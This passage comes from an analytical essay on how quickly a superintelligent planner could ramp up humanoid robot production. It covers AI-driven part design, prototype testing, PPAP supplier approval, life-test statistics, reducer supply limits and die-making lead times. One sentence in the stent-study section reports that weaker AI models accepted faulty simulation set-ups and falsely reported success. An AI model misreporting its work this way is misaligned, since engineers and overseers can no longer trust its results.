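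Development of the whole vehicle speeds up far less. GM wants more of its models to reach the showroom in about two years instead of the usual four to five, according to AInauten's *General Motors Is Cutting Its Development Cycles in Half* (2026). Meeting that goal would make development two to two and a half times faster. BYD and other Chinese companies already take two years or less, so GM could probably get some of the gain by organising its work as they do.

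These are all company figures. An academic test of AI on a single part shows more clearly where the time goes. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. The model could change about 1,650 values in the design and was allowed 15 simulations, including one of the original. It reduced the strain in the stent's bends by 32%, and the model calls cost $19. Tosca, a standard industrial optimiser, reduced the strain by about 10% with the same number of simulations.

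The run took 35 hours. Fourteen simulations of about two hours each took roughly 28 of those hours, so the AI's reasoning took at most a fifth of the time. The simulations mostly ran one after another because the team shared its software licences with colleagues. A planner with more licences and computers could have tried several designs at once, although it would still have needed some results before choosing the next design.

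People had to prepare the simulation and write the code that let the AI change the stent's shape, and every new part needs its own version of that code. Starostina and colleagues didn't let the AI set up the simulation because weaker models had accepted faulty set-ups in a simpler test and reported success. A superintelligent planner could presumably do this work itself. The first four steps in the table would then take days instead of months, provided the planner had accurate scans of the building and reliable data on the machines.

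### Why engineers still build prototypes

A simulation's accuracy depends on the measurements that go into it, and friction is a common weak point. In deep drawing, a press pushes a flat metal sheet into a die to form a cup. The metal then springs back a little, so the toolmaker has to shape the die to allow for this. *Detailed experimental and numerical analysis of a cylindrical cup deep drawing* (2017) fitted the friction value in its model to an experiment. Raising that value increased the predicted springback. Dividing the sheet into smaller elements also increased it, but the finer model took about 4.6 times as long to run.

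AI can make such predictions much faster. *StampFormer* (2026) describes a model that quickly predicts how a pressed sheet will thin and stretch. The model was accurate overall but less consistent for aluminium than for steel, probably because aluminium strains more sharply in small areas.

Wear is even harder to predict. According to *Simulating sliding wear with finite element method*, measured wear coefficients, which measure how quickly a surface wears away under a given load, vary by 40 to 60% in either direction. In the simplest wear law, the life of a part is inversely proportional to this coefficient. Suppose a simulation predicts that a finger joint will last 12 months. If the true coefficient is 50% higher than the one in the model, the joint will last 8 months, and if it is 50% lower, 24 months. Engineers can narrow the range by measuring wear on the actual material. One model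 of a tungsten carbide composite came within about 8% of the measured wear depth, but only after its developers had calibrated it with rubbing experiments.

Gradual damage and contact between parts also take a lot of computing time to model. Starostina and colleagues' two-hour simulation covered only the stent's expansion. Before expansion, a surgeon's device has to crimp the stent onto a balloon, and a fuller simulation that included crimping and damage took 17 to 39 hours per run. One of the AI's earlier designs had 25% less strain than the original in the short simulation but only 14% less in the fuller one. Nobody has yet tested the design on a physical stent.

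A robot's hand combines all these difficulties, since it has many small moving parts that rub, bend and knock against things. Tangermann (2026), citing The Information, reports in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* that Tesla has struggled for over a year to make Optimus's hands durable and to assemble them reliably. By August the company was making several hundred robots a week, but most were in effect still prototypes, which it kept for its own testing and data collection.

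### How a planner could use fewer trials

Better models can still replace many physical tests. GM halved the time its electric drives spent on a dynamometer, a rig that loads a motor and measures its output, by doing much of the calibration on a virtual version, according to *General Motors Cuts Testing Time in Half by Simulating E-Drive System*. The figure comes from MathWorks, which sells the software. GM says physical testing "remains essential" but has become more targeted.

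An imperfect simulation can help engineers choose which designs to test. Even if a wear model can't predict exactly how long a finger joint will last, it can often show which of twenty designs will last longest, because an error in the wear coefficient affects similar designs in much the same way. The engineers can then build the best three instead of all twenty.

Suppose the 16-week design stage in the earlier hypothetical schedule consists of four rounds, each with one week of thinking and three weeks of building and testing a prototype. Instant thinking would cut the stage to 12 weeks, a speedup of 1.33. If better predictions also halved the number of rounds, it would take 6 weeks, a speedup of 2.7. Building several versions in parallel might reduce it to a single round of 3 weeks. Most of the gain in this example comes from needing fewer rounds.

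Durability tests limit how much time this can save. Todd assumes that a robot works for three years. Even if engineers could wear out a hand ten times faster than normal use, they would need almost 16 weeks to simulate three years of work. Pushing the hand harder might break it in ways that ordinary use never would. The planner may do best to start production before the test ends and make the hands easy to replace. This would save several months but risk having to replace many hands. Tesla has taken a step toward easier replacement by developing a glove with touch sensors that users can swap, instead of building the sensors into the hand.

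### Choosing a product that suits existing machines

So far the planner has taken the product as given, but its strongest option is to change the design, because design choices often cause the slowest steps in a conversion. For example, if a robot's forearm needs a complicated casting, the factory has to wait for a mould, but if engineers redesign it as folded sheet metal, a shop with a laser cutter and a bending machine can start making it within days.

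Fortune (2026) quotes a stronger version of Musk's point about new parts, that the speed of a ramp is "inversely proportionate to how many new parts and steps there are". If that were literally true, halving the number of new parts and steps would double the speed. It is only a rule of thumb, but it suggests that designs with fewer of them would save time. Denain and Rivière note that Optimus has about 50 actuators (the motors and mechanisms that move its joints) in each hand, so a million robots a year would need 100 million of them. Warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require such hands, and better software has already allowed robots with simple grippers to do some precise tasks, so a planner trying to ramp up quickly would probably start with grippers.

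Simple designs usually cost more per part. The table below compares ways of making one metal part for a robot. The figures are invented except for the price of the die, which matches a $250,000 retooling cost in an example from *Managing the Process of Engineering Change Orders* (Terwiesch and Loch, 1999). A soft tool is a die or mould made of a material that is easier to cut but wears out sooner. Here it lasts for 20,000 parts.

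| Method | Tooling cost | Weeks saved | Running cost per part | Total cost per part, 1,000 made | Total cost per part, 100,000 made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated die (20-week wait) | $250,000 | 0 | $5 | $255 | $7.50 |
| Soft tool | $40,000 | 14 | $8 | $48 | $10 |
| Cutting and bending sheet | $5,000 | 19 | $25 | $30 | $25.05 |
| Joining simple pieces by hand | $10,000 | 18 | $40 | $50 | $40.10 |
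| 3D printing | None | 19 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Machining from a solid block | $10,000 | 18 | $90 | $100 | $90.10 |

The die becomes cheaper than bending after 12,250 parts, which is the $245,000 difference in tooling divided by the $20 saved on each part. An ordinary company planning to make 100,000 parts would wait for the die, but a company that expects its robots to be extremely valuable would bend the parts instead. Suppose 500 parts in each robot cost $20 more this way, adding $10,000 to its price. If the robot did $240,000 worth of work a year, as in Forethought's calculation, it would earn back the difference in just over two weeks, whereas waiting for the die would take 20 weeks.

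But the number of machines becomes a problem at high volume. If each robot needs 500 bent parts and each part takes two minutes to bend, making a million robots a year would keep about 1,900 bending machines busy around the clock. About 80 presses could make the same number of parts if each stamped one every five seconds. Bending and printing can therefore deliver the first few thousand robots sooner, which lets engineers start trials and find design flaws earlier. To reach a million a year, the company would still need either the dies or the use of many other companies' workshops. It could order the dies at the start and switch when they arrive, but engineers would have to test the robot again with the new parts, since a stamped or cast part may fail differently from a bent one.

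Binder has applied the same idea to energy. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites his minimal design for a solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and that could double in weeks. The design exists only on paper, but it shows how much a growth forecast can depend on whether the planner is allowed to change the product.

### Building robots without production lines

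A more radical suggestion is to do without the production line. One reader of Todd's essay points out that individuals can build impressive mechanical hands in a workshop, so robots with good enough hands should be able to build more such hands without new heavy machinery. Students have already used about $30,000 worth of parts to make a remote-controlled robot that can fold laundry and make a bed.

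Assembly labor would not be much of an obstacle. If putting a robot together by hand takes 500 hours, 250,000 people each working 2,000 hours a year could assemble a million robots a year. A robot that worked as well as a person for 20 hours a day would work 7,300 hours a year and could assemble about 15 others in that time, so the robot workforce would grow very quickly if the parts were available.

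The parts are the main difficulty. The students bought their motors and electronics from factories with production lines of their own. Robots could machine gears by hand-loading ordinary machine tools, but this would be slower than using a dedicated line, and the number of machine tools would limit the rate of production. The plan also requires robots with reliable, dexterous hands from the start, which Tesla has not yet managed to make. According to Tangermann, Optimus can take days to learn a basic task. Until that changes, people would have to do the assembly.

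People have done something similar in Ukraine. According to Denain and Rivière, Ukrainians began making FPV drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, in artisan workshops without ordinary factory infrastructure, and production grew to more than 2 million a year. So a country can make a useful flying machine in very large numbers without first building large factories.

Drone production is a weaker precedent for humanoids. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb, while drone production is more likely to run short of propellers or perhaps chips. A simple wheeled robot with grippers would be closer to the drone case than Optimus is. World drone production also grew more slowly than the workshops did. Denain and Rivière estimate that the war raised the growth of world FPV production from 11% to 32% a year, a rate at which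 output doubles in two and a half years. The world figure includes established producers, so it understates how fast the workshops grew from almost nothing.

### How rushed design fails

The usual problem with rushing a design is a late change that turns finished tools into scrap. Terwiesch and Loch, who studied the development of a car's heating and cooling system, cite earlier research in which changes took up a third to a half of engineering capacity and accounted for 20 to 50% of tool costs. These figures are from the 1990s, but the problem persists. Kratzer, Bauch and colleagues examined 3,561 change orders from three vehicle projects in *Reasons for Engineering Changes Affecting Part-specific Tools* (2021), and say that changes to such tools are especially slow and costly.

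A small change to one part of a product can require changes to others. Tesla moved some of Optimus's actuators into the forearm to make the hand more precise. This made the robot heavier, so the company began looking for lighter materials, DIGITIMES reported in July 2025. Around that time, Tesla stopped buying parts while it carried out a major redesign. It cut its 2025 production target from at least 5,000 robots to 2,000, according to heise online's *Optimus Bot* (2025). Drew's *Why Hands Are a Handful for Tesla's Humanoid Robots* reported that some nearly complete robots sat unused because they had no hands or lower forearms.

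A superintelligent planner could handle design changes much faster than people do. When a water pipe leaks in a prototype car, engineers log the fault, meet to discuss it, reproduce it, compare solutions and ask for approval before anyone orders a new pipe. Terwiesch and Loch cite a finding from aircraft manufacturing that only 8.5% of the time such changes take is useful work, and most of the rest is spent waiting for someone to get to them. If a planner removed all the waiting, changes would go through about 12 times faster. That is an upper limit, because some of the waiting is for suppliers to make the new part, and the engineers still have to test it.

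The planner would also reject more changes. In another of Terwiesch and Loch's examples, a different rubber for the pipe saves 50 cents a car on 200,000 cars, or $100,000 a year, but requires $250,000 of retooling. The change would take two and a half years to pay back, and a project manager they interviewed vetoed anything that took more than two.

A planner with plenty of money might order tools before the tests are complete. Suppose the last test takes 8 weeks and a die takes 20. If the design passes, a company that ordered the die at the start of the test has it in week 20 instead of week 28. If the design fails, the toolmaker starts again in week 8 and finishes in week 28, so the company loses the price of a die but no time. This is a good bet for one part, but a robot needs all its parts. If 50 dies each have an independent 5% chance of a late change, there is only about an 8% chance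 that none has to be remade. In the other 92% of cases, the full set arrives no sooner than if the company had waited, and the scrapped dies have taken up machines that other tools needed.

The gamble works much better if the planner can tell which parts are likely to change. It can then freeze the design of the torso and legs early, order their dies, and make the hands with soft tools or by machining until testing ends. Tesla is taking a larger risk. According to Owens, Musk told investors in October that the "vast majority" of the Fremont line was in place, although the design was still changing. Tesla will have gained months by starting early if the remaining changes affect only the hands, but it will have to rebuild part of the new line if they spread to the rest of the robot. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports trouble with the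 automated equipment as well as the hands.

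## Qualifying suppliers and parts

Supplier qualification took 44 weeks in the hypothetical schedule given earlier. The table below splits those weeks into steps, with a guess at how long each would take if a superintelligent planner were in charge.

| Step (invented figures) | Weeks with ordinary staff | Weeks with a planner | What fills the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding suppliers and comparing quotes | 6 | 1 | Waiting for suppliers to answer |
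| Negotiating the contract | 4 | 1 | Waiting for suppliers to agree |
| Making the supplier's tools | 16 | 16 | Cutting metal and waiting for machines |
| Making first samples and correcting them | 5 | 3 | Trials |
| Capability study and full-rate production trial | 2 | 2 | Trials |
| Life test | 6 | 6 | Trials |
| Documents and approval | 5 | 1 | Waiting for the supplier's managers to sign |
| Total | 44 | 30 | |

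The planner saves 14 weeks, making this stage 1.5 times faster. It could ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes on the same day and negotiate with all of them at once, while a purchasing department usually works through a short list. It could also write the documents as results came in.

### The part approval process

Car companies check new parts through the Production Part Approval Process (PPAP), published by the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body. According to AIAG's *Production Part Approval Process (PPAP)* (2006), the process is meant to determine whether a supplier understands the customer's requirements and could meet them consistently in a real production run at the quoted rate. Some robot suppliers work in a similar way. In *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), the brand director of EYOU, a Shanghai company that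 makes robot joints, says it adopted the car industry's quality system because robotics had no established standards.

Prestolite, which makes vehicle electrical equipment, lists the 18 elements of a full PPAP file in its *Supplier PPAP Handbook* (2018). Some describe the plan, such as a drawing with every dimension numbered, a diagram of the production steps and an analysis of how each step might go wrong. Others are evidence, including measurements, material tests, sample parts and proof that the gauges give consistent readings. The last is a warrant, a signed summary of the file. The customer chooses one of five submission levels. At Level 1 the supplier sends little more than the warrant, at Level 3 it sends samples and all the supporting data, and at Level 5 the customer reviews everything at the supplier's plant.

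The evidence has to come from real production. Prestolite normally wants a run of at least 300 consecutive parts, made by the regular workers with the final tools at the normal speed. If a mould has four cavities, the supplier must measure parts from all four. For the most important dimensions, the supplier also calculates a capability index:

Cpk = distance from the average to the nearest limit / (3 × standard deviation)

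Prestolite asks for a capability index of at least 1.67, which means the average must be at least five standard deviations from the nearest tolerance limit. If a shaft may be up to 0.05 mm thicker or thinner than specified and the average is exactly on target, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.01 mm. Measuring the shafts takes hours, but if the index is too low, the supplier has to adjust the machine or correct the tool and then make another run.

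Germany's car industry association, the VDA, sets out its own version of the procedure in *Quality Assurance of Supplies* (2026). Approvals build on one another along the supply chain, so a gear must be approved before the joint maker can complete its own approval. If each company waited for the previous one to finish a six-week life test, testing a gear, a joint and a complete arm would take 18 weeks. A planner could start all three tests within days of each other, but if the gear failed, the companies would have to repeat the joint and arm tests.

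### How long approval takes

Some component makers publish typical times for preparing a PPAP. Littelfuse's *How long does a customer PPAP take to create* gives averages of one day for Level 1, four weeks for Level 3 because of the amount of data to collect, and six months or longer for Level 5, depending on how complex the new product is. Gore's *PPAP (Production Part Approval Process) Overview* gives three to five weeks for most levels. Gore's figure is for vents it already makes, so it leaves out tooling.

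New electronic parts can take much longer. According to TDK's *How long does it take to complete a PPAP*, reliability testing includes environmental tests of up to 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Lead-free parts also need a test of up to 3,000 hours, or 125 days, for tin whiskers, fine metal hairs that can grow from a tin coating and cause a short circuit. Better planning would not shorten the whisker test, because the hairs need time to grow.

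A chip shortage in 2025 suggests that finding a new supplier is not always the main delay in replacing a part. In October the chipmaker Nexperia warned car companies that it could no longer guarantee deliveries, according to VDA (2025). European carmakers expected their stocks to last only a few weeks, while approving other suppliers and building up their production would take several months (their association, quoted in European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*). Space Daily reported that the French parts maker Valeo had already found alternatives for 95% of the volume it bought from Nexperia, but its customers had not yet approved them.

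Nexperia's chips were relatively easy to replace because they are standard components, which S&P Global describes as much easier to substitute than chips designed for one application. However, the carmakers were pressing governments for a quick solution and had a reason to stress how long the alternatives would take. Their estimate also combines approval with adding capacity, so it doesn't show how much time faster approval alone would have saved. Suppliers that already had a second source could simply start using it.

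Companies could remove some of the approval work without any AI. The VDA's 2026 edition bases the amount of evidence a supplier must submit on the part's risk, and in some cases lets suppliers refer to unchanged documents from an earlier approval. It also gives customers two weeks to react when a supplier proposes a change. If the customer doesn't reply in that time, the supplier has to ask again and set a new deadline. An AI on the customer's side could answer the same day.

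### How many parts have to pass

The number of parts in a test depends on how sure the customer wants to be. Suppose each part has a probability R of surviving. The chance that n parts all survive is Rⁿ. To be confident at level C that the reliability is at least R, the customer needs enough parts that a worse product would pass with a probability of no more than 1 − C. If the test allows no failures, this gives

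n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence requires testing 299 parts with no failures, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is 298.1. Showing 99.9% reliability with the same confidence requires 2,995 parts. If the customer accepts one failure, the 99% test requires 473.

If inspectors checked all 300 parts in Prestolite's run and found no defects, they could be 95% confident that less than 1% of the parts the process makes are defective, but they would still not know how long the parts last.

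Even 99% reliability is a low standard for a robot's gear units. If a humanoid has 30 gear units and each has a 99% chance of lasting a year, only 74% of the robots will get through the year without a gear failure. Raising that to 99% of robots requires each gear unit to be about 99.97% reliable, and demonstrating that reliability requires testing 8,943 units. If the company had 299 complete robots, which contain about that many gear units, it could test those instead.

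A planner can't reduce these sample sizes if the test is the only evidence, but it can build more test rigs. With 299 rigs, testing 299 parts takes no longer than testing one. The sample size then determines how much money and material the testing needs, and the length of a single test sets the minimum time.

### Making the life test shorter

Engineers can quickly test parts that are idle most of the time by leaving out the pauses. A driver who uses a window switch 20 times a day for 15 years presses it 109,500 times, and a machine that presses it every two seconds can do the same in 61 hours. A robot joint that works 20 hours a day has little idle time to remove, so testing it for one year's work, or 7,300 hours, takes 304 days even if the rig never stops.

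The usual alternative is accelerated life testing, in which engineers apply more heat, load or vibration than the part will meet in use. For chemical ageing they often use the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here the temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin), and E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly heat speeds up the ageing. Suppose an electronic part runs at 55 °C in use and 125 °C in the test. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, the part ages 78 times faster in the test, and 1,000 hours of testing represent almost nine years of use. If E is 0.5, it ages only 22 times faster, and the same test represents two and a half years. A planner that knew the chemistry better could choose the right value, but it would need measurements at several temperatures to confirm it.

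A common rule for rolling bearings is that life falls with the cube of the load. Doubling the load would then wear out a bearing eight times faster and reduce the 304-day test to 38 days. But too heavy a load may cause a different kind of failure, such as overheated grease, and make a good design fail the test. More dangerously, a short test at high load can pass a bad design because it misses damage that comes with age, such as corrosion or slowly hardening seals.

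Testing more parts can also replace some of the time. Engineers often describe the chance of surviving to time t as exp[−(t/η)^β], where η sets the typical life and β describes how failures are spread over time. When β is 1, parts fail at random, and when it is higher, they wear out with age. If the test lasts k times the required life, the number of parts becomes

n = ln(1 − C) / (k^β × ln(R))

A test that runs for half the required life needs 597 parts if failures are random. If β is 3, it needs 2,385, because parts that wear out rarely fail early. The engineers also have to know β in advance. If they assume random failures but the gears actually wear out, a test in which all 597 gears pass will make them look much more reliable than they are.

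Earlier data help most when the part has not changed. Suppose 400 similar gears have already passed, and the engineers count each as half a test. They would then need 99 new passes instead of 299. The tests run side by side, so this saves gears but not time. If the robot uses exactly the same gear under the same conditions, they can skip the life test. According to 虎嗅网's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026), one unnamed robot maker has worked with the Chinese gear company Leaderdrive for more than ten years, so it should have plenty of such data.

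| How engineers test a year of robot work | Time needed | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Normal load, without stopping | 304 days | The rig reproduces real use |
| 2,385 gears for half the required life | 152 days | They know how failures are spread over time (β = 3) |
| Double load | 38 days | The cube rule holds and the failures are of the same kind |
| 2,385 gears, half the life, double load | 19 days | Both of the above |
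| An unchanged gear with a good record | None | The new robot treats the gear like the old one |

A planner could also learn more from each test by measuring the gears every few days. If the play between the teeth grows steadily, two weeks of measurements may be enough to predict when it will become too large. Cracks give less warning, so some parts would still need the full test.

Sharing test results would save more work. Chen Wankai, who founded a Chinese maker of robot joints, says there are no common rules for testing how long joints last, so companies duplicate one another's tests (证券时报's *人形机器人商业化提速* (2026)). China has revised its national standards for one important type of robot gear for the first time in more than three decades. The new versions take effect in April 2027 (Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026)). A planner that dealt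 with every supplier could agree on a single test with them much sooner.

### Shipping before the tests end

The planner in the invented example needs 30 weeks if each step waits for the one before. Running the six-week life test alongside the capability study and production trial reduces this to 28 weeks. Starting shipments after the production trial, while the life test continues, reduces it to 24. That is below the 26 weeks at which suppliers would stop delaying the faster equipment schedule described earlier.

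Some approval rules let suppliers ship parts before full approval. PPAP has an interim status that lets a supplier ship parts for a limited time or in a limited quantity. Gore's customers can sign a waiver for the first shipment. Prestolite, however, grants no interim approvals.

Shipping robots before the life test ends can look very attractive. Suppose a company ships 4,000 robots during the four weeks it saves, the life test has a 10% chance of revealing a bad joint, and replacing the joint costs $2,000 per robot. The expected cost is $200 per robot. If a robot does $240,000 worth of work a year, four extra weeks are worth about $18,000. The company should ship early, as long as a failing joint only stops the robot and doesn't make it drop a heavy load on someone.

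The calculation changes if replacement parts are scarce, because repairs use parts that could go into new robots. Repairing 4,000 robots with two bad joints each takes 8,000 gear units, enough for about 270 new robots. If the fault appears only after a year, when the plant is making a million robots a year, the recall is hundreds of times larger.

General Motors approved an ignition switch in 2002 although samples turned more easily than its own specification allowed, as the supplier, Delphi, told congressional investigators in 2014. A jolt or a heavy key ring could turn off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. More testing would not have helped much, because the samples had already failed to meet the specification. A planner that refused parts outside the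 specification, or connected the early reports of stalling cars, could have prevented most of the harm. Early shipping is therefore safer under such a planner than under GM's management of the time, but only for faults that leave some trace in the data before they hurt anyone.

### Why one missing part stops the line

A line that has hip joints for 1,000 robots a day and wrist joints for 200 can finish only 200 robots a day. Workers can assemble the other 800 without wrists, but they can't test them fully, and the unfinished robots soon fill the building. A shortage of very cheap parts can limit output in the same way. A single missing chip can prevent a supplier from assembling a control unit, or a carmaker from completing the car, according to electrive's *Automotive industry warns of production disruptions amid semiconductor crisis* (2025). Unqualified parts hold up production just as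 missing ones do, even if the warehouse is full of them.

The scarcest parts for humanoids are probably precision reducers, the gear units at the joints. Denain and Rivière compared the world's annual output of each component with the number a fairly simple humanoid needs.

| Component | Humanoids a year that current world supply could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints under heavy load such as the thighs | 500,000 |
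| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for tight spaces such as wrists | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid robot in the estimate uses six, so the supply is enough for about 500,000 robots a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes that no other machines use the reducers. Hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would lower the limit to under 170,000 robots a year if the mix of reducer types stayed the same.

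Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. If demand for robots surged, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Other components would then limit robot production unless their output grew too. A tenfold increase in reducers would supply 5 million robots a year, but current torque sensor output would cover only a quarter of them.

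Newer figures suggest that strain wave reducers may be scarcer than Denain and Rivière assumed when they put world output at about 12 million a year. According to 中财网's *人形机器人爆发* (2026), Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan has capacity for 3.47 million in 2026, and its Chinese competitor Laifual will have capacity for 800,000 after an expansion. Leaderdrive had capacity for 640,000 in 2025, according to 中财网's *人形机器人需求爆发* (2026). Together, these three companies could make about 4.9 million reducers, enough for about 410,000 humanoids at the 12 per robot implied by the table. This total leaves out other manufacturers. MarketPublishers' *Global Robotic Harmonic Drive Reducers Market* puts production for robots at only 1.65 million in 2024, though such market reports differ widely in what they count.

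Capacity is growing unevenly. Leaderdrive used only 68% of its capacity in 2025 and has delayed a project to add capacity for a million reducers a year by two years, to the end of 2028. 虎嗅网 links the delay to the variety of robot designs, which makes switching quickly between models more useful to the company than adding volume. Laifual, in contrast, ran at 95% of capacity in the first half of 2026, shipped 112% more reducers than a year earlier, and had orders for over 400,000 more at the end of July. To increase tenfold over three years, output would have to multiply by 2.2 every year, and a thirtyfold increase would require multiplying it by 3.1. Laifual has roughly matched the lower rate for one year, starting from a small base, but the whole industry would have to sustain that rate for three years.

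EYOU has a more ambitious target: it sold 95,000 complete joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026. If it succeeds, it will show that joint assembly can grow tenfold in a year. A million joints would be enough for only 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids, at 20 to 40 joints each, and EYOU will need gears for every joint.

Better manufacturing methods could raise output faster than adding more of the same machines. 科学网's *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量* (2026) quotes the China president of Schaeffler, a German parts maker, as saying that the company has found a way to stamp a reducer component that others machine. Schaeffler plans to begin producing humanoid gearboxes in Germany in 2027 but has not disclosed how many (Humanoid Guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*). Stamping is much quicker than machining, but a new process normally requires a new approval, so robot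 makers would have to test the stamped gears before using them.

A planner could help most by giving gear makers certainty about what to build, which they now lack. If all the converted plants used the same few joint sizes, Leaderdrive would have less reason to wait until 2028, and one set of life tests could serve every plant. The gear makers would still need more gear-cutting machines, whose builders also have order backlogs.

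## Building the dies, machines and automation cells

In the hypothetical schedule, equipment fabrication took 36 weeks and was the longest step on the critical path. Toolmakers and machine builders work on any one order for only part of such a period, and the casting or half-built machine waits in a queue for the rest. How much time a planner could save depends on how long the work itself takes and how many other plants need the same workshops.

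### From order to finished die

A stamping die has two heavy halves that shape a metal sheet between them when a press closes. A large panel usually goes through several dies in turn, and the first, the draw die, does most of the forming. The table shows the stages of building a 15-tonne draw die. The working times are rough estimates that assume people and machines work day and night and never wait for each other.

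| Step (estimated figures) | What happens | Working time, days | Lead time, weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers draw the die and simulate how the sheet will flow | 8 | 6 |
| Casting | A foundry packs sand around a foam pattern, pours in iron and lets it cool | 8 | 6 |
| Rough cutting | Machinists remove most of the surplus metal | 3 | 2 |
| Heat treatment | Toolmakers harden the parts that will wear | 2 | 1 |
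| Finish cutting | Machinists cut the exact surface | 3 | 2 |
| Fitting | Toolmakers assemble the die and correct how the halves meet | 5 | 2 |
| Tryout | Toolmakers stamp trial panels, measure them and correct the die | 21 | 11 |
| Total | | 50 | 30 |

Published figures support three of these lead times, and the other four are guesses. The Fabricator's *Lean tool and die solutions* gives a hypothetical example of cutting die design from six weeks to eight days. Lethbridge Iron Works, a Canadian foundry, quoted six weeks for grey iron castings in March 2025, although its moulds are much smaller than a car die. For tryout, *Integrating 3D Non-Contact Measurement in the Die Tryout Business Process* (Hammett, Geddes and Guzman, 2008) reports that a fairly complex panel typically needed five to nine rounds of correction over 9 to 14 weeks.

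Work fills 50 of the 210 days, so a die that never had to wait would be ready 4.2 times sooner.

Tryout takes longest because the metal springs back after pressing, and a correction in one place can spoil another. The surfaces where panels meet usually have to be within half a millimetre of the design. Stamping a panel takes seconds, but each round of tryout lasted 11 to 13 days, according to Hammett and colleagues' figures. American Machinist's *Stamping out die defects* reports that American carmakers were spending about $700 million a year on designing, testing and correcting dies, about half of it on fixing unexpected errors.

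Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Digital modelling for stamping* (2007) credits simulation with cutting the time for tryout and engineering changes by 50 to 60%. Today's toolmakers may need fewer rounds than the table includes, which would leave a planner less time to save.

Some tryout rounds are also unnecessary. The manufacturers whom Hammett and colleagues surveyed said they ended up relaxing a tolerance or moving a target on more than 90% of parts. If they had known at the start which errors would not matter in the finished car body, they could have left those errors alone. For one panel from below the windscreen, the team scanned the whole surface, worked out which errors mattered and needed only one round of rework. If a planner could do the same for the die in the table, tryout would take two rounds over 6 working days instead of seven rounds over 21. The die would then need 35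 days of work, a sixth of its original lead time.

### What limits the working time

Cutting speed is one limit on how fast castings can be machined. Suppose machinists have to remove a tonne of iron, about 139,000 cubic centimetres, with a large mill that cuts 200 cubic centimetres a minute. Rough cutting then takes about 12 hours, plus the time to set up the castings and change tools.

For finish cutting, the mill moves a round-ended cutter back and forth in narrow passes. If each half of the die has 3 square metres of surface and the passes are 0.5 mm apart, the cutter travels 6 km per half. At 5 metres a minute this takes 20 hours, or 40 hours for both halves. The passes leave small ridges of height

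h ≈ s² / (8r)

where s is the distance between passes and r is the radius of the cutter. With a 15 mm radius, the ridges are about 0.002 mm high. Doubling the spacing would halve the cutting time but make the ridges four times as high, and someone would have to polish them off.

Using a separate mill for each half saves 20 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, the cutting costs $8,000 either way, so the only extra expense is a second set-up. Dividing each half into four segments and using eight mills would reduce the cutting time to 5 hours, but toolmakers would then have to line up the segments to within a few hundredths of a millimetre. If that took a day, the extra division would save no time, and the joints might leave marks on a visible panel.

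Cooling is harder to speed up. The time a casting takes to solidify rises with the square of the ratio of its volume to its surface area, so a wall half as thick solidifies in about a quarter of the time. A planner could specify thinner walls with ribs, or several small castings bolted together. Opening the mould early is risky because iron that cools unevenly can warp or crack. Tool steel has to be heated through and cooled to harden it, then put back into the furnace for tempering, often twice. More furnaces would treat more dies at once but would not speed up any single die. Hardening only the edges that wear, with a laser or an induction coil, can take hours instead of days.

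Newer toolmaking methods also combine fast steps with slow ones. One process makes small tools by spraying molten metal onto a pattern. It builds up a block 18 cm square and 10 cm thick in nine minutes, but a finished tool typically takes ten days, or five at best. Printing metal is usually slower than milling it, but the printers can run unattended, according to The Fabricator.

Quickly made tools may also wear out sooner. AK Stamping's *State Of The Art Processes* lists soft prototype tools that are available in three to five days and last for about 1,000 parts. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory printed hot-stamping die survived 25,000 cycles. A line making a million robots a year, with one such part in each, would use 1,000 parts in less than nine hours and 25,000 in about nine days. Choosing a product that needs few dies, as discussed earlier, would avoid much of this problem.

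An engineer who commented on Binder's growth model suggests making everything smaller, because most industrial processes run faster at a small scale. A machine a fifth of the normal size might finish a proportionally smaller part in a fifth of the time. Ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The idea might help with gears for robot fingers, but a die for a torso panel has to be as big as the panel.

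Shipping a die can take longer than all the cutting. A die from Asia might take five weeks to reach an American plant by sea and a few days by air. At an assumed $5 a kilogram, flying a 15-tonne die costs $75,000. At the $240,000 a year assumed earlier, a robot earns $20,000 a month, so the flight pays for itself if it lets the plant deliver four robots one month sooner.

### Machine tools and robot cells

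A robot cell consists of a robot arm with its gripper, part holders, sensors, a safety fence and a control unit. The builder buys most of these from other companies. Suppose the arm takes 8 weeks to arrive, the part holders 6 and the control unit 14, and the builder then needs 4 weeks to assemble, program and test the cell. The cell would be ready after 18 weeks. Doubling the builder's speed would save only 2 weeks. Finding a control unit that could arrive in 4 weeks would save 6, because the builder would still have to wait 8 weeks for the arm.

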